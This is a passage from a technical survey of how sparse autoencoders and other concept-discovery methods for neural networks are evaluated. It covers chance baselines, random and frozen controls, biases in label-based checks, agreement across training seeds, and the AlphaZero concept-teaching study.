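The number of dimensions matters much more than the number of atoms. A best cosine of 0.3 would be far above chance in the first three rows and below it in the last.

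The atoms of the standard SAE that Zhang and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small mostly had cosines of 0.1–0.2 with their nearest token. The formula gives 0.17 for 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions, so those atoms were about as close to tokens as random directions would be. Cho and colleagues found much higher cosines for public SAEs on the same model, averaging 0.392 even for latents that did not represent a single token. The difference may arise because most atoms in the standard SAE hardly moved from their random starting positions.

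The formula is too crude for very few dimensions, but chance is a serious problem there. If we pair 16 random atoms one to one with 16 random directions in eight dimensions, the average cosine should be roughly 0.5. The lowest matching score in Xiao and Wilson's stretching experiment was 0.506, so at that point the SAE may have recovered almost nothing.

Uneven activations raise the chance level too, because atoms and references then crowd into the same few directions. If both follow the same uneven distribution, we can replace d with an effective number of dimensions:

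(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

If 100 of 768 dimensions have ten times the variance of the others, the effective number of dimensions is about 261, and the chance cosine for 16,384 atoms rises from 0.16 to 0.27.

Neural collapse is the extreme case, because with ten classes the activations vary in only nine dimensions. If a dictionary has 1,000 random atoms in that space, the best cosine with any given readout row is typically about 0.85, above the usual threshold for a close match.

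Random controls should therefore be as uneven as the real directions. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), which tests whether latents can stop a language model from revealing personal information, first compared the latents with uniformly random directions. Such directions might disrupt the model more just because it rarely produces activations along them, so the paper adds a second control. This replaces each chosen latent's atom with the atoms of 20 other active latents from the same SAE, at the same positions and strength.

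### Partly random sparse autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE types on artificial data, where three missed over 90% of the true directions. They also ran the same four types on SynthSAEBench. With 20 active latents, TopK had an average nearest-atom cosine of 0.64, while the others had between 0.31 and 0.44 despite explaining 77–84% of the variance. Matryoshka came last, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it best on the same generator. The dictionary size, training settings or scoring rule may matter as much as the type of SAE.

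On real language models, they compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that training could only partly change:

- The Frozen Decoder keeps its atoms at their random starting values, but its encoder learns.
- The Frozen Encoder keeps its encoder directions random, but its thresholds and atoms learn.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder can move its atoms, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

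If the standard tests measure learned concepts, fully trained SAEs should do much better than all three baselines. Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines matched them on interpretability (0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). For interpretability, one language model described each latent and another used the description to predict which passages would activate it. The causal editing scores come from RAVEL, which tests changing one fact at a time.

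The table shows the results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active at a time.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. The 0.69 for sparse probing comes from the Frozen Decoder, and the 0.73 for causal editing comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. Sparse probing uses only the encoder, which is still trained in the Frozen Decoder, so its good score is not evidence that random latents do well. The Frozen Encoder is the better control for that test, and it scored 0.08 lower than the trained SAE.

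The causal editing scores also have a high floor. On Llama-3-8B, one baseline had zero explained variance and chance-level probing accuracy (0.5), but still scored 0.485 on causal editing. The score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving the others alone, and an SAE that does nothing leaves the others alone. If the floor is similar in Gemma, the Frozen Decoder's 0.554 is less than a third of the way from the floor to the trained SAE's score.

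The Soft-Frozen Decoder is less random than it sounds. An atom made of 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular concept direction satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept, far above the chance level of 0.10. This objection is weaker under tighter constraints. When the atoms had to keep a cosine of 0.95 with their starting directions, which limits their cosine with a perpendicular concept to 0.31, the causal editing score fell only to 0.681 and the sparse probing score to 0.637.

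Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests across layers, models and baselines, with three training runs each. Trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines match trained SAEs in general. But the gaps are small enough that, as they conclude, a good score on these tests cannot by itself establish that an SAE has learned the model's concepts. They describe the result as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than of SAEs themselves.

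Chanin's audit partly answers this objection, since it supports sparse probing as a rough guide to recovery. Other comparisons with random dictionaries favour SAEs more clearly. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) set its criterion for success in advance and compared an SAE with a random encoder of the same width. On biomedical matching tasks, the SAE led by 0.10–0.13 in mean reciprocal rank, a score that is 1 when the correct match always comes first. The control was imperfect because 11% of the random latents were never active in a calibration sample.

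In *SAE-Audit* (2026), a regression that discards unhelpful inputs kept 107 SAE latents for a task about the sample sizes of clinical trials, compared with 408 directions from a random dictionary of the same size. This suggests that the SAE concentrated the relevant information in fewer latents. But *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which studies a model of patients' disease histories, found that random directions beat the SAE on some measures of selectivity, even though the SAE reconstructed the activations almost perfectly.

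None of these baselines could easily produce a close match with a readout row. In Gemma-2-2b, the Frozen Decoder's best atom for a given row would have a cosine of about 0.10 with that row, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder's could reach about 0.68. Unless the activations are very uneven, chance is mainly a problem for weak cosines and scores based on labels.

### Random networks

Comparison with a random dictionary tests whether the SAE has learned anything from the activations, while comparison with a random network tests whether the model has learned anything that the SAE could find.

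*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper reproduces the effect by running 300 film-review sentences through a version of BERT with random weights and finding components that correlate with the reviews' sentiment. Correcting for multiple tests would remove those correlations. According to the paper, a harder problem is an effect that is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

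Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found this kind of effect in SAEs. They used the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- the normal trained model
- a version with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
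- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding left in place
- the model as it was before training
- a control that gives a token a new random vector each time it appears

The next test measured how well descriptions written by a language model predicted where each latent was active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was larger in small models.

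The control suggests that the high scores come from latents for individual tokens, which are easy to describe. An SAE can find such latents even in a random network, because the network still turns the same token into similar activations. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. It became more spread out in later layers of the trained models, while latents in the randomised models continued to respond to one or a few tokens.

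Their conclusion covers only the average scores. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models, and they cite earlier work that found clear differences for one-layer language models and chess models. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed it partly to the automatic scoring procedure.

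*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that stability across seeds can distinguish the two cases. SAEs trained on a random GPT-2 also got high interpretability scores, but their latents did not reappear when the SAEs were retrained with a different seed. Stability is an imperfect test, though, because requiring it would also discard many latents that might be real. In a study Chanin cites, only about 30% of latents recurred between seeds.

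For comparisons with readout weights, the most useful control randomizes the layers but keeps the trained embedding and unembedding. If a model uses one matrix for both, its token vectors can still match the readout rows after passing through random layers. Any match that an SAE achieves in this control does not depend on what the layers have learned.

### A design that limits the problem

A researcher can combine these controls in one comparison:

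1. **Keep the head out of discovery.** The method should not use the readout weights, the scores or the token vectors, either in training or in choosing settings such as the number of latents.
2. **Hold out some classes.** Train the classifier on 90 of 100 classes, freeze it, and run the discovery method on images from all 100. Then fit new readout rows for the other ten and compare the atoms with those separately.
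3. **Generate random references.** Draw random directions with the same covariance as the real readout rows and repeat the whole comparison with them, including the pairing.
4. **Permute the classes.** Match atoms to rows, then test whether each latent is active on its matched class more often than on a randomly assigned one.
5. **Separate selection from scoring.** Choose latents, thresholds and layers on one set of inputs and report results on another.
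6. **Include poor methods.** Run the same comparison with randomly sampled activations, with frozen encoders and decoders, and on a network with random weights.

The held-out classes address shared origin most directly, because the network was never trained to align its activations with those rows. But the new rows are fitted probes, not weights that the original model uses, so making the references more independent of the model's training also makes them less a part of the model.

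The covariance in step 3 matters because a control can be too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, found that every concept easily passed a test that shuffled its values across space. Shuffling destroys the smoothness that any such network would produce, even without training. The paper therefore requires each result to exceed the 95th percentile of results from untrained networks and networks trained on other equations. For a ten-class classifier, random references with the covariance from step 3 lie in the same nine-dimensional space as the real rows, so a method that beats them has found the rows themselves, not just the space that contains them.

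Permuting the classes in step 4 leaves the matching score unchanged, just as shuffling a decoder does, so the permutation is useful only for checks that connect a latent's activity to a particular class.

These controls need not take much compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that with B random repetitions the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 repetitions are enough to get below 0.05. Drawing new references requires no retraining. Frozen SAEs and random networks take more compute because each needs its own training run.

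## Concepts without labels: what the checks favour and what they miss

Even with every control in place, readout rows and probes cover only concepts that have an output or a label. They give no direct evidence about concepts that nobody has named, which are the main reason for using unsupervised methods.

### Directions that leave the output unchanged

Centring makes the rows of the readout matrix add up to zero, so any one row can be computed from the others. With K classes, the centred rows span at most K − 1 dimensions. For a ten-class head on an activation of 512 numbers, that is at most nine dimensions, which leaves at least 503 others. Moving the activation along any of these changes all ten scores by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities don't change.

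A random direction has on average only 9/512 of its squared length, about 1.8%, inside the nine dimensions. If a concept's direction had nothing to do with the classes, even the best combination of readout rows would typically have a cosine of only about 0.13 with it. More classes reduce the problem but may not remove it. ResNet-50 normally has 1,000 classes and 2,048 numbers in its last activation, so its head ignores at least 1,049 dimensions.

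In a fully collapsed classifier, the activations do not vary at all along the ignored dimensions. But many networks never collapse fully, and PolarBERT, the neutrino model, kept information about clean events that its direction head hardly used but a second head relied on.

A concept can also lie within the nine dimensions without having its own row. Suppose a collapsed ten-class network represents stripes with a direction that raises the scores for "zebra" and "tiger" equally. That direction has a cosine of 0.67 with each class's row, which is too low for a close match. PolarBERT's direction head likewise depended mostly on a direction that matched none of the validated concepts.

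In the three language models that Xiao and Wilson examined, the readout matrix had as many non-zero gains as the activation had dimensions, so every direction affected some token's score. But each row of the matrix belongs to a token, and the row for "sarcastic" raises the probability of writing that word. A model could represent that a text is sarcastic without being about to write the word, and no row would correspond to that representation.

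### Two dictionaries with the same score

Suppose a ten-class network represents 200 further concepts that have no labels. Dictionary A contains only the ten class directions, while dictionary B contains those ten plus all 200 unlabelled concepts. Both have a perfect matching score of 1, because one-to-one pairing ignores surplus atoms. Dictionary B would still score 1 if we replaced its 200 unlabelled concepts with random directions.

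Penalising surplus atoms would make matters worse. Rocchi and colleagues use a score that takes each atom's highest correlation with any labelled concept and averages these values over all atoms. If the 200 unlabelled concepts each have a best correlation of 0.1 with the classes, dictionary A scores 1 and dictionary B scores (10 + 20)/210, or 0.14, even though B describes the network far better. In their experiments, this kind of alignment fell as dictionaries grew, which they attribute to concepts spreading over more atoms. The example shows that it would also fall if the extra atoms represented real concepts without labels.

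The same problem affects the choice between methods. If one method finds all ten classes and 20 of the unlabelled concepts, while another finds eight classes and 120 unlabelled concepts, a check against the classes favours the first. A researcher who repeatedly tunes a method against this check will tend to get one that is good at finding labelled concepts.

### How a list of labels takes shape

Labelled concepts differ from other concepts in predictable ways. In *ConceptBasis*, Zhou and Gerych (2026) describe every step of making one list of labelled concepts, for photographs of objects. They asked an AI model to propose one- or two-word properties for 18,211 images. They told it to exclude non-visual facts, parts specific to one object, and properties that applied to only one kind of object or to nearly all of them. This produced 1,349 phrases. They dropped the rarest, leaving 642, and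 merged phrases with similar uses into 303 groups. They then removed a few near-duplicates and kept the 256 most common groups.

These steps suit the goal of giving each concept its own direction in a 256-dimensional space. But a discovery method graded against the list would get no credit for finding properties that are rare, that take a sentence to describe, or that the AI model did not learn.

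In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues similarly argue that learning from labels favours simple concepts that people know how to annotate, such as tense, pronoun use or language. Their method replaces concept labels with groups of model behaviour, such as refusing a request or answering it. It looks for directions that have to change for the model to move from one group to another, and assumes that for some pairs of groups, changing one concept is enough. On artificial data with two planted factors, mixed linearly, the recovered factors had a mean correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.76 for an ordinary autoencoder. However, the data were designed to satisfy the assumption, and the method can find only concepts that affect the chosen behaviour.

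In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter network that plays chess at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be recognised in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strong play. A check against human chess concepts would therefore favour dictionaries from the early layers. The deeper layers may contain concepts that players have no words for, which such a check would miss, though the lower accuracy could also mean that the familiar concepts are still there in a less accessible form.

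### When the name is missing but the concept is not

A check that relies on names can also fail for a concept that has a label. SpLiCE explains the embeddings of CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space. It rewrites an image's vector as a sum of a few atoms, each named after a word. For 174 concepts whose names appear in SpLiCE's vocabulary, Zhou and Gerych checked whether the atom with exactly the same name was active on images showing the concept.

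On average, the atom with the right name was zero for 92.7% of the images that showed the concept. For 41 of the 174 concepts, it was zero for all of them. The atoms detected their own concepts barely better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.536.

| Image | Inactive atom | Active atoms include |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | animal | tiger, wildlife, threatened |
| Strawberry | fruit | strawberry, produce |
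| Stereo | electronic | stereo, radio, cassette |
| Tortilla | edible | tortilla, recipe, pancakes |

Anyone reading the active atoms would know that the first image shows an animal. SpLiCE used only about 13.5 atoms per image, and once "tiger" is active, adding "animal" improves the reconstruction too little to justify another atom. The incentive is the same as in feature absorption.

The 92.7% figure does not separate such substitutions from images where the concept is missing from the explanation. The four examples show the effect but not how common it is, and the image labels came from an AI model that makes mistakes. Simple directions based on group averages detected the same 174 concepts with an AUROC of 0.907, but in a different image model, so this is only indirect evidence that CLIP's vectors contain these concepts. A fairer test would be to choose a small group of atoms using some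 images and check whether it detects the concept in others.

### From known concepts to unknown ones

Researchers who check a method against labels usually want to draw a conclusion about concepts without them. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The method recovers most labelled concepts.
2. It does so without help from the labels.
3. Unlabelled concepts resemble labelled ones in everything that affects recovery.
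4. It will therefore recover most unlabelled concepts too.

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the first two premises by controlled rediscovery. They trained SAEs on activations from DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, using pictures from ImageNet. They then used ADE20K, a different collection in which people have marked which parts of each picture show a person, a toilet and so on. For each class, they found the latent that best predicted it and measured its average precision, which is high when the patches that activate the latent most strongly belong to the class. They counted a class as recovered if the average precision was at least 0.3.

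| Method | Mean average precision | Classes recovered |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| PCA | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| Semi-non-negative matrix factorisation | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| Basic SAE | 0.224 | 26.4% |
| Matryoshka SAE with TopK | 0.389 | 57.6% |

The best SAE recovered over half of the classes without training on segmentation labels. Some of its lead over PCA may come from having 16,384 latents to choose from, compared with PCA's 256 components. But the number of candidates cannot explain the whole lead, because k-means also had 16,384 clusters and did worst. The 0.3 cutoff is lenient, so a latent can count as recovering a class without marking the object accurately.

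The second premise holds only in part. Beattie and colleagues kept the labels out of SAE training but used labels from ADE20K's training images to choose which SAE and which layer to report. They measured the results on separate images, so this choice did not directly inflate the scores, but a researcher looking for unknown concepts would have no labels to guide it. The objects themselves were not withheld either, because many of them also appear in ImageNet's images.

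The third premise is the weakest. In a second experiment, the same approach recovered seven of ten labelled body parts in photographs of fish, and it was more accurate for parts that covered more of the images. If unlabelled concepts tend to be rarer, the success rate on labelled concepts will overstate the rate on unlabelled ones. Suppose a method finds 90% of common concepts and 10% of rare ones. If 80% of labelled concepts are common but only 20% of unlabelled ones are, the method will find 74% of the labelled concepts and 26% of the unlabelled ones.

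Success also depends on the model. When Beattie and colleagues replaced DINOv3 with another image model, Perception Encoder, the SAE recovered only 9.2% of the ADE20K classes, even though it reconstructed the activations better. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work on another.

It would be sounder to measure recovery separately for common and rare labelled concepts, and to expect similar rates only for unlabelled concepts of similar frequency. But recovery also depends on how strong a concept is and whether a stronger one in the same activation overshadows it, and nobody can measure these properties for unidentified concepts.

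Even if a dictionary contains an unknown concept, someone still has to notice it among thousands of atoms. Beattie and colleagues tried this with *Heliconius* butterflies, where different species have evolved almost identical wings. They ranked latents by how well each one separated two lookalike subspecies, using

selectivity = 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|

This approach needs labels for the subspecies but not for the wing markings. A butterfly specialist on the team examined the top five latents for each of three pairs of subspecies. Between 60% and 100% of them corresponded to markings that biologists already use to tell the subspecies apart, such as the shape of the rays on the hindwing.

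This is a realistic way to search for new concepts, and the top-ranked latent was a known marking in all three pairs. But the test counts only known markings as successes. A latent that matched none of them could be noise, or it could be a marking that biologists have overlooked, which would be a real discovery. Beattie and colleagues describe their work as validating the tool, with the discovery of unknown phenomena still to come.

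### Labelled concepts as a partial check

Rocchi and colleagues defend a weaker conclusion. They argue that, among the many dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well, one is more plausible if a small set of its atoms can rebuild concepts that people expect to find. They call this a "partial sanity check", and they do not expect a good SAE to match every labelled concept or to contain only labelled concepts.

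To compute coverage, one of their scores, they find the best reconstruction of each labelled concept's direction as a sum of atoms with non-negative weights, penalising the total weight. Coverage is the total squared length of these reconstructions divided by that of the original directions. To test whether their scores can detect a bad dictionary, they compared trained SAEs with untrained ones.

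| ImageNet, ViT image model | Trained SAE | Untrained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.013 | 0.914 |
| Variance in labelled concepts predicted from the latents | 0.763 | 0.204 |
| Average alignment of directions and activity | 0.343 | 0.134 |

The untrained SAE scores far better on coverage. Random atoms point in all directions, so sums of them can reach almost any direction. With twice as many random atoms as dimensions, as in this experiment, there is about an even chance that non-negative sums can reach every direction. Trained atoms cluster in the directions where activations lie. High coverage is therefore not evidence that an SAE has discovered concepts, and Rocchi and colleagues recommend reading it only alongside the other scores.

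The other two scores favour the trained SAE, but less clearly on a smaller collection of bird photographs. With ResNet-50, the trained latents predicted 96% of the variance in the labelled concepts and the untrained latents predicted 85%. Without an untrained SAE for comparison, a high score on these photographs would seem much more impressive than it is.

The defence works for its limited purpose. If a dictionary does no better than an untrained one on concepts that the network clearly represents, we have good reason to distrust it. But Rocchi and colleagues also use the scores to choose settings, and recommend a dictionary about twice as large as the activation. That size suits the labelled concepts, but a dictionary that also has to hold many unlabelled ones might need to be much larger, and we could not tell this from the scores.

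### Discovery as a different task

Peng and colleagues reject the assumption that performance on known concepts predicts usefulness for discovery. SAEs have done poorly at detecting a concept the researcher has already chosen, and at steering a model towards it. Kantamneni and colleagues found this for detection on 113 tasks. In another evaluation, with 500 concepts, prompting and fine-tuning both beat SAEs at steering. Discovery has to find the concept that these tasks supply, and the methods that beat SAEs at detection don't produce a list of candidates.

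One explanation for the poor detection results is that an SAE's latents are an imperfect summary of the activation, so a classifier that uses them has less information than one that uses the activation itself. This is a disadvantage only for someone who already knows which concept to look for.

In their main example of success, researchers trained an SAE on embeddings of news headlines, selected the latents that best predicted how many readers each headline attracted, and had a language model describe what each latent responded to. The descriptions became hypotheses, such as that headlines expressing surprise attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model directly, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

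By the same argument, an unreliable latent may be good enough. A latent that misses half of the relevant headlines would be a poor detector, but it could still suggest a correct hypothesis. Once a description exists, a researcher can label headlines for the concept directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE, and a false hypothesis would fail that test.

That later test catches false discoveries, but it can't reveal concepts that no latent suggested, because nobody will test them. The test also establishes a fact about headlines rather than about the model, since surprise could attract readers even if the embedding model represented it completely differently from the latent that suggested it. Researchers still need interventions to show that a model uses a discovered concept. In another of the examples, latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active before a language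 model wrote the second line of a couplet, which suggested that it planned the rhyme in advance. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model.

Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer to the question, even if the concept itself is familiar, such as surprise. Their approach also depends on describing the concept in words. They therefore make a strong case for using SAEs to find unexpected roles for familiar concepts, but a weaker one for using them to find concepts that people lack altogether.

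### Agreement between dictionaries

One way to check a dictionary without labels is to train a second one and see whether the same atoms appear. If the atoms reflect the network, they should not depend on chance differences between the dictionaries' training runs.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents one to one, once by encoder rows and once by atoms, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of 32,768 latents were shared on the small model Pythia-160M, but only 30% of 131,000 on Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

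Many of the unshared latents seemed meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict fairly accurately where the latent was active. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but discarding all the unshared ones would also discard latents like this one. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the model's concepts.

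Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a more optimistic explanation. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed set, and prove that a well-trained sparse dictionary too small to hold them all will recover the most common ones. If pᵢ is how often concept i occurs, and T(m) is the sum of these frequencies for all concepts beyond the m most common, a dictionary with m atoms is guaranteed to recover concept i whenever

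pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

for some constant C. For example, if frequencies fall as 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, so the number of guaranteed concepts grows as √m. A dictionary four times as large would be guaranteed to recover twice as many. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more than the theorem guarantees.

The theory predicts that atoms in a small dictionary should reappear in larger ones, and that dictionaries trained on different texts should share whatever the texts have in common. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested this on two large text-embedding models. About 70% of the atoms in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Between SAEs trained on different text collections, 26–59% of atoms matched. For PCA, the figure was at most 15%, and usually about 1%.

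| What differed between the dictionaries | Share of directions that matched |
|---|---|
| Random seed, Pythia-160M | 42% |
| Random seed, Llama 3 8B | 30% |
| Size, from 4,096 latents to every larger size | 69–73% |
| Training texts | 26–59% |

All four rows use a cutoff of 0.7, far above what chance would produce in thousands of dimensions, but they are not directly comparable. The seed figures come from different models and require the encoder rows to match as well as the atoms. The 70% also amounts to only about 2,900 atoms, or 2% of the 131,072 in the largest dictionary. The other 98%, where rare concepts would be, could be much less stable. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones. Checks based on persistence therefore favour common concepts, as checks based on labels do.

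Their results also bear on whether larger dictionaries lose broad concepts. For words beginning with A, the best latent's accuracy fell as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The drop disappeared when smaller SAEs could use as many latents at once as the largest ones, which suggests that too strict a limit on active latents caused much of it. But these SAEs describe whole texts, so the results may not apply to token-level SAEs, where Chanin and colleagues found that absorption increased with size.

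### Can a method be made more consistent?

If instability comes from the training method rather than the network, a better method should reduce it. An ordinary SAE estimates all its latents in one step, which may not give the best combination of atoms for a particular activation. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a search for the best sparse combination for each activation, and adds a penalty when similar atoms are active together.

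On artificial data, this recovered the planted directions almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including some where ordinary SAEs failed. Across methods and settings, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions, and agreement in the strength of the latents correlated at 0.99 with recovery of the true strengths. These correlations are the best available evidence that consistency is worth measuring when the truth is unknown. But the artificial data fit the assumptions of sparse methods, and Choi and colleagues say that consistency alone does not establish recovery.

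On real models, the average cosine between matched atoms from different seeds was 0.84. That was 17.6% higher than the average for six types of SAE, but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. The consistency of latent strengths improved more, by 13.3% over the best competitor.

The new method also found about 9,000 consistent atoms in CLIP, compared with 4,000 for a basic SAE. In one case, the basic SAE had one atom for beer bottles, while the new dictionary had five related atoms, including ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. A check with only the label "beer bottle" would miss these distinctions. On sparse probing with labelled concepts, the new method did about as well as ordinary SAEs, so that test alone would give a researcher little reason to prefer it.

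Consistency can mislead, as one of their control experiments shows. Without the penalty on similar atoms, the average cosine for CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 atoms were near-copies of others. If each run contains many copies of the same easily found direction, the copies can match one another and raise the average, even though the dictionary holds fewer distinct concepts. Anyone reporting consistency should therefore remove duplicates first.

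### Stable mistakes

A method can produce stable results without finding the network's concepts. PCA always produces the same components from the same data, apart from their signs and any ties in variance, so it agrees completely across seeds. Changing the training texts is a harder test, and PCA mostly failed it.

Dictionaries can also agree because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's researchers that every SAE in the GemmaScope collection did. Agreement among those SAEs could partly reflect the shared seed, so it is weaker evidence than agreement among SAEs with independent seeds.

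Independently trained dictionaries will repeat the same mistake if the training objective favours it. If every tree in the data stands beside a pavement, one atom for "tree beside a pavement" scores better on the training objective than two atoms, one for each concept. Dictionaries of every seed and size could then contain the same mixture. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg have to exclude such cases from their theorem, because no method can separate two concepts that always occur together in the data. New data where trees and pavements occur separately could reveal the mixture, which is another reason to vary the texts as well as the seed.

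The opposite error is also possible, since two dictionaries can agree about when a concept is present and disagree about its direction. Suppose a broad concept with direction a₁ is present whenever a narrow one with direction a₂ is, as "animal" is with "tiger". If their strengths are z₁ and z₂, then for any positive number λ,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

Both sides describe the same activation with the same number of active latents, and each latent is active on the same inputs. But the narrow concept's direction has changed from a₂ to a₂ − λa₁. If a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular and of equal length, and λ is 2, the cosine between the old and new directions is only 0.45. Comparing atoms would therefore show a mismatch even though the latents' activity agrees perfectly. This is why the version of the theorem that covers hierarchies guarantees only that a dictionary recovers which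 inputs contain each concept.

### Teaching concepts to people

Agreement between dictionaries doesn't show whether anyone can understand or use a concept. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Because it never studied human games, it could have learned ideas that human players lack.

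*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) describes a method that uses convex optimisation to find vectors in AlphaZero's activations that represent concepts. Schut and colleagues first checked the method on chess concepts that already had labels. They then searched for new concepts and kept only those that could be taught to another AI system through example positions and that seemed new compared with human play.

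Finally, they showed four top grandmasters positions illustrating the remaining concepts, and all four improved at solving such positions. Labelled concepts served here as a preliminary check, and the evidence for the new concepts came from a test that didn't require naming them.

This is stronger evidence of meaning than stability, because a meaningless direction probably wouldn't select positions from which experts could learn something general. But four players are a very small sample, and they might have improved by getting used to AlphaZero's style. Comparing them with players who studied AlphaZero positions unrelated to the concept would help rule out that explanation.

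The players also learned from positions selected using the vector, so their improvement does not show that the vector separates AlphaZero's concepts correctly. A vector that mixed two related ideas could still select instructive positions. The filters would discard any idea that a few positions cannot convey, even if AlphaZero relies on it heavily.
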